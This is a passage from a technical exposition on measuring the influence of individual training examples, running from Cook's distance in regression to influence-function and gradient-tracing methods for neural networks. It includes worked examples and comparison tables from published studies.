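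The choice of loss still affects the observed influence, which can be large for one coefficient and negligible for another. Cook worked out how far removing an observation shifts the prediction at any set of inputs, relative to that prediction's standard error. This relative shift is largest at the observation's own inputs, so if it is small there, no other prediction changes much relative to its standard error.

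The chi-squared result from the previous section does not apply when p exceeds 1, because it assumed p independent movements. One observation moves the estimate along a single line, however many coefficients the model has. The ratio follows the distribution of a squared t variable, which is an F distribution with 1 and n − p − 1 degrees of freedom, scaled by (n − p − 3)/(n − p − 1) so that its average is 1.

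### Sixteen years of employment

Parsons and Bao analysed the American employment figures that J. W. Longley published in 1967 to test the accuracy of regression programs. Six economic variables predict total employment in each year from 1947 to 1962. Counting the intercept, p is 7, which leaves 8 degrees of freedom for the test and makes the factor 6/8.

Parsons and Bao report the largest observed influence for 1951, at 0.399, followed by 1962, at 0.304, both in squared millions of workers summed over the sixteen fitted values. Including 1951 shifts a typical fitted value by about 160,000 workers, out of more than 60 million. In the table below, the leverages, and the influences for 1950 and 1956, follow from figures that Cook published for the same data.

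| Year | Leverage | Observed influence | Expected influence | Ratio | Size of t | Probability of a ratio this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 0.09 |
| 1951 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 2.55 | 1.8 | 0.10 |
| 1956 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 3.53 | 2.2 | 0.06 |
| 1962 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 1.18 | 1.3 | 0.25 |

The highest ratio, 3.53, belongs to 1956. It gives t² = 3.53 × 8/6 = 4.71, so t is about 2.17. With 8 degrees of freedom, good data would produce a value at least that extreme about 6% of the time, so we would expect about one such year in sixteen by chance. A standard correction for sixteen tests lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.003, which requires a ratio of about 13, far above that of any year.

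If seven times the ratio followed a chi-squared distribution with seven degrees of freedom, a ratio of 3.53 or more would have a probability of 0.0009. Using that incorrect distribution would have wrongly marked 1956 as an outlier, even after correction for sixteen tests.

The year 1951 is worth checking because of its influence on the fit. Cook notes that looking for the largest residual or the largest leverage would have missed it, because it is only moderately high on both. It was also the first full year of the Korean War, which may be why it fits less well. An unusual year of this kind reflects real economic conditions, so it is no reason to delete the row. Plummer found a clearer case of a real but unusual observation in data on hourly bicycle hire in Washington in 2011. The most surprising hour began at midnight on 2 May, when crowds gathered in the city after President Obama announced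 the death of Osama bin Laden.

### Testing whole clinics

Testing observations one at a time can miss a group of bad ones, as in the earlier example of a thousand poisoned copies. Statisticians call this masking. Plummer illustrates it with an artificial dataset in which ten outliers lie close together, and no method that tests single observations can identify them.

One remedy is to test a whole group together, if the auditor knows the groups in advance. Parsons and Bao did this with HIV tests from prenatal clinics in Swaziland, removing one clinic at a time. Three clinics had high ratios: FLAS (2.40), Vuvulane (2.31) and King Sobhuza II (1.69). A fourth, Dwaleni, was not flagged because its sample was small, 238 against an average of about 695. Chance alone can make the prevalence in a small sample look odd, and the expected influence accounts for that, so a clinic with a real fault and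 few patients can go unnoticed.

Removing a clinic takes out several observations with different inputs, so the estimate can move in several directions. The ratio then depends on the choice of loss, and the t test no longer gives its probability. In a large sample, a ratio of at least 2.40 has a probability of 0.12 if the movement is along one direction and 0.03 if it is spread equally over five. The ratios for these clinics justify a closer look, but without a reference distribution they do not show that anything is wrong.

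An auditor can get that distribution by simulating datasets from the model and computing the ratio for each one. Parsons and colleagues did this for their Ukrainian data. The records of patients on substitution therapy had a ratio of 1.76 for one of the model's unknowns, and 16% of simulated datasets had more influence. The researchers also found the opposite of masking, in which bad data make good data look suspicious. Records from drug treatment programmes and substitution therapy both seemed surprising until the researchers left out a third source, a series of rapid HIV tests by non-governmental organisations. That series implied a sharp rise in drug use in 2014 and 2015 that no other source supported.

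### Simulating the expected influence

The Swaziland model is a generalised linear mixed model, a kind of regression for outcomes such as test results that lets each clinic differ from the average. It has no simple formula for expected influence. The direct method is a nested simulation, with one loop inside another:

1. Draw a value of θ from the posterior given Y₁, the data from the other clinics.
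2. Simulate the missing clinic's data, Y₂, from that θ.
3. Fit the model again to Y₁ and the simulated Y₂, usually by drawing thousands of values from the new posterior, and record how far the estimate moved.
4. Repeat many times and average the squared movements.

The third step takes the most computation because each pass through the outer loop needs a fresh fit. In *Fast efficient computation of expected value of sample information*, Strong, Brennan and Oakley (2013) say this computation is why few EVSI analyses have been published in health economics.

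Nested simulation also converges slowly. *Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information* (2016) analyses a related quantity, the value of learning some of a model's unknowns exactly. If the two loops are equally long, the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the computation. Halving the error therefore takes sixteen times as much computation, compared with four times for ordinary simulation.

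The estimates are also biased. In the earlier example of nine measurements with a variance of 1, θ has a posterior variance of 0.1 after a tenth measurement. If the inner loop averages M draws, its estimate has an error with variance 0.1/M, and squaring the movement adds this variance to the expected influence. With nine draws the addition is 0.0111, which doubles the true value and halves the ratio. With 999 earlier measurements, 999 draws would still double the true value. A plain nested simulation therefore needs many more inner draws than there are measurements, unless the analyst estimates the bias and subtracts it.

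Parsons and Bao avoid the inner loop by using nearest neighbours. They simulate many pairs of θ and Y₂. For each simulated Y₂, they find the pairs with the most similar data and average their values of θ, which approximates the estimate a refit would give. Averaging too few neighbours leaves noise that inflates the expected influence, while averaging too many mixes in dissimilar data and shrinks it. Close neighbours become rare when Y₂ contains many numbers.

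The regression method from the previous section replaces this local average with a fitted function. *An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information* (2021) uses it for trials already under way, where the results so far play the part of Y₁. The answer depends on the regression. Parsons and colleagues tried three on the hospital records in their Ukrainian study:

| Regression | Squared error on held-out simulations | Estimated expected influence | Fitting time |
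|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.067 | 0.61 | 46 minutes |
| Generalised additive model (a sum of smooth curves) | 0.103 | 0.69 | 54 minutes |
| Linear | 0.309 | 0.47 | under 1 minute |

The highest estimate is almost 1.5 times the lowest, and the ratio would change by the same factor. Even the better methods took about 45 minutes for one data source and one unknown. Parsons and Bao say that computing expected influence is the bottleneck in their approach.

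### Why the ratio needs a second axis

Parsons and Bao plot the ratio against the expected influence, with one point for each part of the data. The observed influence is the product of the two coordinates, so curves on the plot can connect points with equal observed influence. In the employment data, 1956 is at the top left, and 1951 is lower and further right, on a curve of greater observed influence. An analyst with time to check one year should probably check 1951, which ranks third by the ratio alone.

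Leverage, on the horizontal axis, can also reveal errors in the inputs, which the ratio can miss because leverage cancels. Plummer fitted a model that predicts the meat in an abalone, a shellfish, from its sex, weight and dimensions. Two of the 2,835 animals had extreme leverage. One was 127 mm long but recorded as 3 mm high, and the other was 91 mm long but recorded as 226 mm high. Both heights are almost certainly errors. The animal recorded as 226 mm high accounted for nearly half of the total influence. The one recorded as 3 mm high was also influential, but its ratio of influence to leverage was unremarkable because its meat weight was close to the model's prediction. The ratio instead picked out a third animal, with ordinary dimensions and unusually little meat, which had not stood out on leverage or influence.

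A low ratio can also mean that there was nothing to compare the data with. Parsons and colleagues had one survey that estimated drug use by asking people about their acquaintances, and their model included an unknown parameter for its bias. Without the survey, little besides a vague prior constrained this bias, so nearly any result would have been unsurprising. The survey's ratio was 0.04, which on its own would suggest unusually close agreement with the rest of the data. But its expected influence was 0.72, orders of magnitude above that of most other sources, because the other data provided so little information about the bias.

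## Estimating influence without retraining

In linear regression, a formula gives the exact result of every leave-one-out refit from a single fit. Neural networks have no such formula, but the influence function gives a first-order estimate for any model with a smooth loss. Statisticians developed it in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to neural networks. An auditor can use the influence function to estimate observed influence, the numerator of the influence ratio.

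### Giving one example more weight

Suppose that one example z gets a little extra weight ε in the training loss. The best parameters then depend on ε:

$$\theta^*(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n L(z_i, \theta) + \varepsilon L(z, \theta)$$

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla L(z_i, \theta^*(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z, \theta^*(\varepsilon)) = 0$$

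This holds for every small ε, so the derivative of the left side with respect to ε is also zero. At ε = 0, the first term contributes the Hessian H times the rate at which the optimum moves. The second contributes the gradient of the loss on z, written g_z. Hence

$$H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\varepsilon} + g_z = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{d\theta^*}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1} g_z$$

Removing z takes away its weight of 1/n, which corresponds to ε = −1/n. If the optimum kept moving at the same rate all the way, the refit would give

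$$\theta^*_{-z} - \theta^* \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} g_z$$

The gradient describes how z pushes the parameters, and the inverse Hessian determines how far they move, which is farther in directions where the loss is flat. Koh and Liang checked that both parts matter on a logistic regression that tells 1s from 7s in MNIST. When they left the training-loss factor out of the gradient, many images that the model already classified confidently looked influential. When they left out the inverse Hessian, every training 7 seemed to help the model recognise a test 7, although many hurt.

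### Query influence and self-influence

An auditor usually cares about a query behaviour φ more than about the parameters. By the chain rule, removing z changes it by about

$$\phi(\theta^*_{-z}) - \phi(\theta^*) \approx \frac{1}{n} \nabla\phi^\top H^{-1} g_z$$

The sign means the same thing as it does for a leave-one-out refit. (Koh and Liang's formula has the opposite sign because it describes adding weight.) *Concept Influence* (2026) notes that φ has to be differentiable. A right-or-wrong score isn't differentiable, so auditors use a smooth substitute such as the loss.

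Self-influence takes the loss on z itself as the query, which gives

$$\text{self-influence}(z) = \frac{1}{n}\, g_z^\top H^{-1} g_z$$

It estimates how much worse the model would do on z if z had not been in the training set.

Both quantities can be derived from the numerator of the ratio, observed influence. Under a quadratic loss with matrix W, observed influence is the squared movement of the parameters, weighted by W. Substituting the estimated movement into this expression gives (1/n²) g_zᵀH⁻¹WH⁻¹g_z. If W measures only changes in the query behaviour, the result is the square of the query influence. If W is nH, the result is the self-influence. In linear regression, nH is XᵀX, so self-influence is an estimate of Cook's distance without its divisor.

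The line through ten points shows how good that estimate is. With half the squared residual as the training loss, the self-influence of a point is hᵢeᵢ², while the exact observed influence is hᵢdᵢ²:

| Tenth point | Leverage | Observed influence from a refit | Self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 10) | 0.10 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| (25, 22) | 0.87 | 7.8 | 0.13 |
| (25, 10) | 0.87 | 196 | 3.2 |

The estimate uses the residual eᵢ from the line fitted with the point included. A high-leverage point pulls that line towards itself, which shrinks its residual. The estimate is close for (5, 10), but 60 times too small for the two points at x = 25.

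Most points in a large regression have little leverage, so the estimation error is usually small. Estimates for neural networks are riskier, because an example the network has memorised perfectly has a gradient near zero. Its estimated self-influence can then be tiny even if retraining without it would reverse the network's prediction for it.

### Approximating the inverse Hessian

A neural network's Hessian H is large, and the formula is also undefined where the loss is flat or curves downward. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to replace H with G + λI. G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, computed by treating the network's outputs as linear in the parameters, and for common losses it has no downward curvature. The damping term λI adds a little curvature in every direction, so the inverse exists.

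Koh and Liang avoided storing the matrix at all. The product of a Hessian and a vector takes about as much computation as a gradient, and some algorithms can find (G + λI)⁻¹v from such products alone. One of them is LiSSA, which starts from r₀ = v and repeats

$$r_j = v + \big(I - \alpha(\tilde G + \lambda I)\big)\, r_{j-1}$$

Here G̃ is an estimate of G from a small random batch of examples, and α is a step size small enough for the sum to converge. With enough steps, αr approaches the required product. In one dimension, with a curvature of 0.25 and α = 1, the sequence runs 1, 1.75, 2.31, 2.73 and on towards 4, which is 1/0.25. Convergence is slow in flat directions, and with a curvature of 0.001, a thousand steps reach only 63% of the limit.

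LiSSA stores only a few vectors, each with one entry per model parameter. For one query, the auditor runs LiSSA once on the query's gradient and then takes the dot product of the result with each training gradient. Self-influence needs a separate run for every training example, because each example is its own query. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) say in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* that accurate results often take thousands of steps per run.

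Kronecker-factored methods build a compact approximation of the curvature that the auditor can reuse. They work as follows:

1. Treat each layer separately, ignoring curvature between layers.
2. For each example, record the layer's inputs a and the gradient δ of the loss with respect to its outputs. The gradient for the layer's weights is the product δaᵀ.
3. Average aaᵀ and δδᵀ over the training data, which gives two small matrices, A and S.
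4. Approximate the layer's curvature by the Kronecker product of A and S, a large matrix made of every product of an entry of A and an entry of S.
5. To apply the inverse to a gradient V, compute S⁻¹VA⁻¹.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature matrix has 10¹² entries. K-FAC replaces this matrix with two smaller ones that have two million entries in total, but it assumes that the layer's inputs and output gradients are unrelated. EK-FAC partly corrects for this assumption by keeping the directions K-FAC finds and measuring the curvature along each one again in another pass through the data. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used EK-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

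Zhu and Cangelosi conclude that EK-FAC has a much smaller error than LiSSA for large models. They assume that EK-FAC finds the right directions and gets only the amount of curvature wrong, so they leave out the error from ignoring links between layers. EK-FAC also can't reduce its error by running longer, as LiSSA can. ASTRA, a method from 2025, uses EK-FAC to speed up an iteration like LiSSA's.

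### Adding up gradient products over training

A different family of methods follows the training run and needs no Hessian. One step of gradient descent on z, with learning rate η, moves the parameters by −ηg_z. To first order, this lowers the loss on a query q by η times the dot product of the two gradients. TracIn, published in 2020, adds up these products over saved copies of the network, called checkpoints:

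$$\text{TracIn}(z, q) = \sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla L(q, \theta_t)^\top \nabla L(z, \theta_t)$$

The auditor has to keep the checkpoints and compute every example's gradient at each one. When z is its own query, the score is a weighted sum of its squared gradient lengths. Early checkpoints are useful because a mislabelled example still has a large gradient before the network memorises it. Using only the last checkpoint takes less compute but loses this advantage.

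TracIn assumes plain gradient descent, but most language models are trained with Adam. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, which makes the steps more similar in size across parameters. LESS, a method for choosing fine-tuning data, replaces the training gradient with the step that Adam would take. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the calculation, which mixes each example's gradient into the running averages from earlier steps and then computes the resulting step.

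Later training can also amplify or undo an example's effect, which is missed when the effects of separate steps are simply added up. Unrolling methods, such as SOURCE (2024) and MAGIC (2025), carry that effect forward through the later updates. Sindlinger and colleagues say that these methods promise closer agreement with leave-one-out refits but are hard to scale to many queries. AdamW-influence (2026) also tracks Adam's running averages and weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters.

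### Compressing the gradients

A training gradient has one entry per parameter, so storing one for every example is impractical. Random projection shrinks each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix with far fewer rows than columns. Dot products between the projected gradients are close to those between the full gradients. With 10,000 entries per projected gradient, the typical error is about 1% of the product of the two full gradients' norms. This error is harmless for strongly related examples but can exceed a weak influence.

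TRAK, published in 2023, treats the network as linear in its parameters near the trained values and projects each gradient to a short list of numbers. It then applies the inverse-curvature formula to these lists, using a few trained checkpoints. Later methods compress further. In *LoRIF*, Li and colleagues store the projected gradient of a GPT2-small layer, a grid of 192 by 768, as the product of one column and one row. This reduces 147,456 numbers to 960. The full curvature matrix for that layer would still take more than 80 gigabytes, so they keep only its strongest directions. This let them score 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for a model with 70 billion parameters.

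An earlier attempt to scale up Cook's distance used the same idea. In *Influence Sketching*, Wojnowicz, Cruz and colleagues (2016) trained a logistic regression on 2.3 million files, with 98,450 features each, to detect malicious software. They projected the features down to 5,000 dimensions before computing leverage. Deleting the 230,000 files with the highest influence scores and retraining lowered test accuracy from 99.47% to 90.24%, while deleting the same number at random lowered it only to 99.45%.

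The paper's formula for Cook's distance divides by 1 − hᵢ, where its derivation divides by (1 − hᵢ)². This error understates the influence of high-leverage files, but it hardly matters for most files because the average leverage was only about 0.002.

### What the estimates approximate

In the first tests, Koh and Liang compared influence estimates with refits on a small image network that hadn't finished training, and found a correlation of 0.86. Later researchers got much worse results, and some called influence functions fragile.

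Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the disagreement to five sources:

- Warm start. The estimate describes moving from the trained parameters to a nearby optimum. A refit from scratch can end at a distant one that is equally good.
- Damping. The term λ holds the parameters near their trained values.
- Early stopping. If training stopped early, retraining also continues to improve the fit to all the other examples, which has nothing to do with z.
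- Linearisation. The formula extends the initial rate of change in a straight line.
- Solver error. LiSSA and similar algorithms compute the inverse only approximately.

Warm start, damping and early stopping accounted for most of the gap in every model they tried. They therefore defined a quantity that includes all three, the proximal Bregman response function:

$$\arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n D_i(\theta, \theta^s) \;-\; \frac{1}{n} L(z, \theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta^s\rVert^2$$

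Here θˢ are the trained parameters, finished or not, and Dᵢ measures how far the prediction for example i has moved from the current one. The formula describes a network that unlearns z while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to what they were. For each of several networks trained on MNIST, the researchers deleted 20 random examples, one at a time, and compared the predicted changes in test loss with three references. The table gives rank correlations:

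| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 deletions, the correlation between two unrelated rankings would be above 0.45 or below -0.45 about one time in twenty. The correlations with retraining from scratch are all well within that range. Koh and Liang's higher figure came from an easier test. They used a network with 2,616 parameters, started retraining from the already trained parameters, and tested the 100 examples with the largest estimated influence. Most random examples have tiny effects, which are harder to rank and easily lost in the randomness of training.

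Bae and colleagues also found that linearisation error rises sharply as more examples are removed together. The formula is therefore poorly suited to estimating the effect of removing a thousand poisoned copies, even though each copy has little weight.

Current users of influence estimates have adjusted their claims about what the estimates measure. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which looks for the sentences that teach a language model grammar, treats influence as the model's response to giving a sentence more weight rather than as a direct prediction of retraining. This is a weaker measure for an auditor than observed influence, because the rest of the network's behaviour stays close to that of a model that has already learned from the suspect example.

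### Tests on language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions consistently performed poorly in most settings. They attribute this to errors in the inverse Hessian and uncertain convergence during fine-tuning. They also object, more fundamentally, that a change in the parameters need not correspond to a change in the model's behaviour.

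More recent tests give better results, partly because they average out more noise. In the *LoRIF* experiment with 2,550 training runs, the rank correlation between the estimated and measured effects of removing single text sequences was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGRA, an earlier projection method. Estimates for single examples are still far from accurate, even at this small scale and with influence scores averaged over 50 trained models.

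The top of the ranking is more useful. *LoRIF* took the full corpus that those sequences came from, removed the 128 blocks of text with the highest scores for a query, and retrained the model. Perplexity on the query, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text, rose by 0.87. Removing the 128 lowest-scoring blocks lowered it by 0.07. Deleting so few blocks barely shortens training, so most of the rise must come from the choice of blocks. The test covered only ten queries.

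*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* contrasts retraining tests with retrieval tests, which check whether known sources of a behaviour rank first. Sindlinger and colleagues combined the two. They trained one language model on a whole corpus and another without the sentences containing a particular grammatical construction or fact. They kept only the test sentences that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. The removed sentences must have mattered to those results, so a good method should find them.

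Training sentences were ranked by how much more they influenced the correct sentence than a wrong variant of it. For constructions like "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences came from the removed set. The figure was at most 35% for facts and at most 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself", where a keyword search scored 100%. K-FAC did best on grammar, and TrackStar, a projection method, did best on facts. Plain gradient products were the weakest throughout.

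Some of the misses may be sentences that did influence the model. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun but may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects. Such sentences may shape the answer, but they would be of little use to an auditor looking for the source of a false claim.

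### Different quantities and bad estimates

Two methods may rank the same examples differently because one is inaccurate, or because they accurately estimate different things. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases. In its framework, an example's influence has a definite value only once someone specifies the behaviour to measure, the intervention on the example, and the training process that turns the intervention into a new model. TracIn and the influence function can both use the loss on a query as the behaviour and extra weight on the example z as the intervention. They differ in the training process, because TracIn adds up the effects of single training steps while the influence function moves to a new optimum.

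They tested this where approximation error could not be the explanation. They trained a logistic regression on 20,000 images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. Its loss has a single optimum, which they located to high precision. They then ranked 1,000 training images by their influence on each of 1,000 queries, changing one part of the specification at a time. Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two rankings, with 1 for identical and about 0 for unrelated:

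| What changed | Comparison | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Query loss and hard margin (lead of the right class over its strongest rival) | 0.75 |
| Behaviour | Query loss and logit (raw score of the right class) | 0.41 |
| Intervention | Removal and a very small extra weight | 0.98 |
| Intervention | Removal and the largest extra weight tested | 0.77 |
| Training process | One gradient step and five steps | 0.96 |
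| Training process | One gradient step and the inverse-Hessian response | 0.04 |

The last row shows that two reasonable measures of influence can be almost unrelated. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and the query's gradient is 1 in both. A training example with a gradient of 1 in the high-curvature direction scores 1 under both measures. One with a gradient of 0.1 in the low-curvature direction scores 0.1 for a single gradient step but 0.1/0.01 = 10 with the inverse Hessian, so the two measures rank the examples in opposite orders.

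The two measures disagreed less at the top of the list, which is the only part an auditor reads. They shared 38% of their top 5% of images, compared with the 5% expected by chance. But they agreed on whether an image helped or hurt the query only 52% of the time, little better than chance.

Li and colleagues measured approximation error by holding the specification fixed and comparing each first-order estimate with an exact calculation. Agreement fell as the step or the extra weight grew, except for the logit after one gradient step, which needs no approximation because it is linear in the parameters. A small image network, which has no unique optimum, gave a similar result for the training process, with a τ of 0.06. In that network, even removing examples and giving them extra weight produced unrelated rankings.

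An influence ratio depends on all of these choices, and its numerator and denominator must use the same ones. Otherwise, the ratio will no longer average 1 for good data. For instance, an auditor cannot divide a squared TracIn score by an expected influence based on the inverse Hessian.

The choice of loss may matter even when the halves match. In linear regression, one outcome can move the estimate along only one line, so the choice of loss cancelled out. An image in a ten-class problem has ten possible labels, which push the parameters in different directions. A wrong label can look surprising or ordinary depending on which of those directions the loss weights more heavily.

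## Computing expected influence in a neural network

Expected influence, the denominator of the influence ratio, is the influence an example would have on average if its label were still unknown. A classifier assigns a probability to every possible label, so an auditor can compute the influence of each label and average them, weighted by those probabilities. Nobody seems to have published an influence ratio for a neural network, but the calculation follows from the definitions in earlier sections. Most of its parts are standard in active learning, the study of which unlabelled examples are most worth labelling.

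### Averaging over the possible labels

Take self-influence as the estimate of observed influence. Write x for the example's inputs, y for its recorded label, and g_k for the gradient of the loss on x if its label were k. With p(k | x) as the model's probability for label k,

$$\text{observed influence} = \frac{1}{n}\, g_y^\top H^{-1} g_y$$

$$\text{expected influence} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k p(k \mid x)\, g_k^\top H^{-1} g_k = \frac{1}{n}\,\text{tr}\big(H^{-1} F_x\big), \qquad F_x = \sum_k p(k \mid x)\, g_k g_k^\top$$

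The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. F_x is the example's Fisher information, which depends on the inputs but not on the recorded label. *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) defines it as the average curvature of the loss when the labels come from the model's own predictions. An equivalent definition is the average of g_k g_kᵀ.

The result agrees with Parsons and Bao's theorem that, under a quadratic loss with matrix W, expected influence is the trace of W times the variance of the new estimate. Adding x with a random label moves the parameters by about −(1/n)H⁻¹g_k, which has mean zero and variance (1/n²)H⁻¹F_xH⁻¹. Setting W to nH, as for self-influence, gives the trace above.

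For common losses, the Gauss-Newton matrix G is the average of F_x over the training inputs. If G is invertible and replaces H, the expected influences of all the training examples add up to the number of parameters, as leverages do in linear regression.

An auditor who cares about a query has to square an example's influence on it before averaging over possible labels. Xu and Kazantsev (2019), in *Understanding Goal-Oriented Active Learning via Influence Functions*, studied methods that choose the example whose label should most improve some goal, such as accuracy on a test set. They proved that the first-order estimate of this improvement, averaged over the model's own predicted labels, is the same constant for every example, whatever the goal. This is because the predicted probabilities always add up to 1, so the average gradient of their logarithms is zero. Without regularisation the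 constant is also zero, so it can't be used as a denominator.

The influence ratio needs a measure of how far the estimate moved, because measuring influence as a reduction in uncertainty doesn't work either. Kirsch and Gal show that half of tr(H⁻¹F_x)/n is an approximate upper bound on the expected information gain, the average amount by which a label would reduce uncertainty about the parameters. For the tenth measurement in the earlier example, the bound is 0.056 and the exact value is 0.053. But under the Gauss-Newton approximation, the estimated gain from a known label is identical to the expected gain, because the curvature doesn't depend on the label, so their ratio would be 1 for every example, including the mislabelled ones.

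### Two classes

With two classes, 0 and 1, a network needs only one output f, the log-odds of label 1. Let p be the probability of label 1 and ψ the gradient of f with respect to the parameters. For an example with label y, the gradient of the loss is then (p − y)ψ, so the label affects only the gradient's size and sign.

Suppose the model gives the recorded label a probability of q. The squared error (p − y)² is then (1 − q)². The other label has a probability of 1 − q and would have a squared error of q². The average squared error is therefore q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)q², which simplifies to q(1 − q), and

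$$R = \frac{(1-q)^2\;\psi^\top H^{-1}\psi}{q(1-q)\;\psi^\top H^{-1}\psi} = \frac{1-q}{q}$$

Everything that depends on the Hessian cancels. The training loss on the example is −log q, so the ratio equals e raised to the loss, minus 1, and ranks examples in the same order as the loss. In the two-class case, even perfectly accurate influence estimates therefore add nothing to a ranking by loss. The same is true of squared influence on a query, because the query contributes the same factor to the numerator and denominator. Leverage cancelled in the same way in linear regression and also left a squared residual, which here is the squared Pearson residual.

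At q = 0.01 the ratio is 99. The other label would have a ratio of 0.0101, and the average is 0.01 × 99 + 0.99 × 0.0101 = 1, as it should be. If the model is calibrated, labels that it gives a probability of 0.01 occur 1% of the time, so among 10,000 examples for which it is 99% sure of one label, about 100 would have a ratio of 99 even with nothing wrong. Ten mislabelled examples with the same ratio would be hard to find among them.

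A label with a ratio of r has a probability of 1/(1 + r), so a label with a ratio of 8.1 has a probability of 0.11. For the tenth measurement, which had normal noise, a ratio at least that large had a probability of only 0.004. An auditor therefore can't use the same cut-off for both kinds of model, even though the ratio averages 1 in both.

### Three or more classes

A network with K classes has K outputs and turns them into probabilities with the softmax function. Let p be the list of probabilities, e_y a list with 1 for the recorded label and 0 elsewhere, and Ψ a matrix whose rows are the gradients of the outputs. The gradient of the loss is Ψᵀ(p − e_y), and Kirsch and Gal give the Fisher information as Ψᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Ψ, where diag(p) is a matrix with p on its diagonal. The ratio becomes

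$$R = \frac{(e_y - p)^\top M\, (e_y - p)}{\text{tr}\big(M\,(\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top)\big)}, \qquad M = \Psi H^{-1} \Psi^\top$$

M is a K × K matrix that sets the weight given to errors in each class. With two classes, M reduces to a single number, which cancels, but with three, only its overall scale cancels.

Suppose a model gives an image a probability of 0.90 for the digit 7, 0.09 for 1 and 0.01 for 4. In the simplest case, M weights all the classes equally. The observed influence of a label with probability q is then proportional to 1 − 2q + s, and the expected influence to 1 − s, where s is the sum of the squared probabilities, here 0.8182. The next table compares equal weights with three other choices:

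| Recorded label | Probability | Loss | Ratio, equal weights | Ratio, errors weighted by 1/p | Ratio, only the error in class 1 counts | Ratio, only the error in class 4 counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 2.4 | 9.0 | 5.1 | 10.1 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 9.9 | 49.5 | 0.10 | 99 |

The ratios in each column average 1 when weighted by the probabilities. For equal weights, the sum is 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.09 × 9.0 + 0.01 × 9.9.

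Equal weights give the same order as the loss, but on a very different scale. A label of 4 is one-ninth as likely as a label of 1, but its ratio is only 10% higher. Both labels are almost as far from the prediction as they can be, so the squared distance hardly distinguishes them. Dividing each class's squared error by its probability separates them again.

The last two columns could arise when the auditor measures influence on a query. If the query depends only on the error in class 1, a label of 4 has a ratio of 0.10, the same as the label the model gives the highest probability. The auditor would overlook a label to which the model assigns a probability of only 1%, because the label is surprising in a direction that doesn't affect the query.

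With several classes, the ratio can add information to the loss because it can separate confident disagreement from ambiguity. Suppose the model gives a smudged digit a probability of 0.1 for each of the ten classes. The loss is 2.3 whatever the label, nearly as high as for the image above with a label of 1. But with equal weights, the smudged digit's ratio is 1.0, compared with 9.0 for that image. Any label would have been equally surprising for the smudged digit, so the recorded label is not evidence of a mistake.

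An auditor doesn't need influence estimates to get that benefit. The equal-weights ratio uses only the model's probabilities. Many active-learning methods, Kirsch and Gal note, consider only the last layer of the network and treat the earlier ones as fixed. If an auditor does this and uses the K-FAC approximation from the previous section, M becomes

$$M = (a^\top A^{-1} a)\; S^{-1}$$

where a is the list of inputs to the last layer, and A and S are the two small matrices of K-FAC. The first factor acts like leverage and cancels. The second is the same for every example, so the auditor needs to compute it only once. Influence estimation contributes something new about an individual example only if M changes shape from one example to the next, which in practice means using gradients from earlier layers.

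### Moving a label

A single influence score is not enough to compute the denominator, because expected influence depends on what would have happened with other labels. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (Geertsema and Geertsema, 2026) studies the target-response Jacobian, which contains this information. It measures how each prediction changes when a training label moves slightly. The paper proves that the influence of an example's weight on a prediction is this sensitivity multiplied by the example's residual. For softmax, the influence is the sum of this product over the classes, so a single score does not preserve the sensitivity for each class.

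They tested this on a small network trained on 2,000 MNIST images. For one training image at a time, they moved between 1% and 30% of the label from its true class to a random other class, and continued training from the existing parameters. The Jacobian predicted the resulting changes in the network's outputs with an R² of 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average change. Ordinary influence scores had an R² of −0.20 for the same changes, because they don't depend on which class the label moves to. The exact Hessian would be impractical to use in a large network, and replacing it with the Gauss-Newton matrix lowered the Jacobian's R² to 0.74.

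The class-by-class sensitivities in M are therefore measurable, at least in a small network. Expected influence requires them to be accurate over a larger change than this test did, because it replaces the whole label rather than up to 30% of it.

### Error times variance

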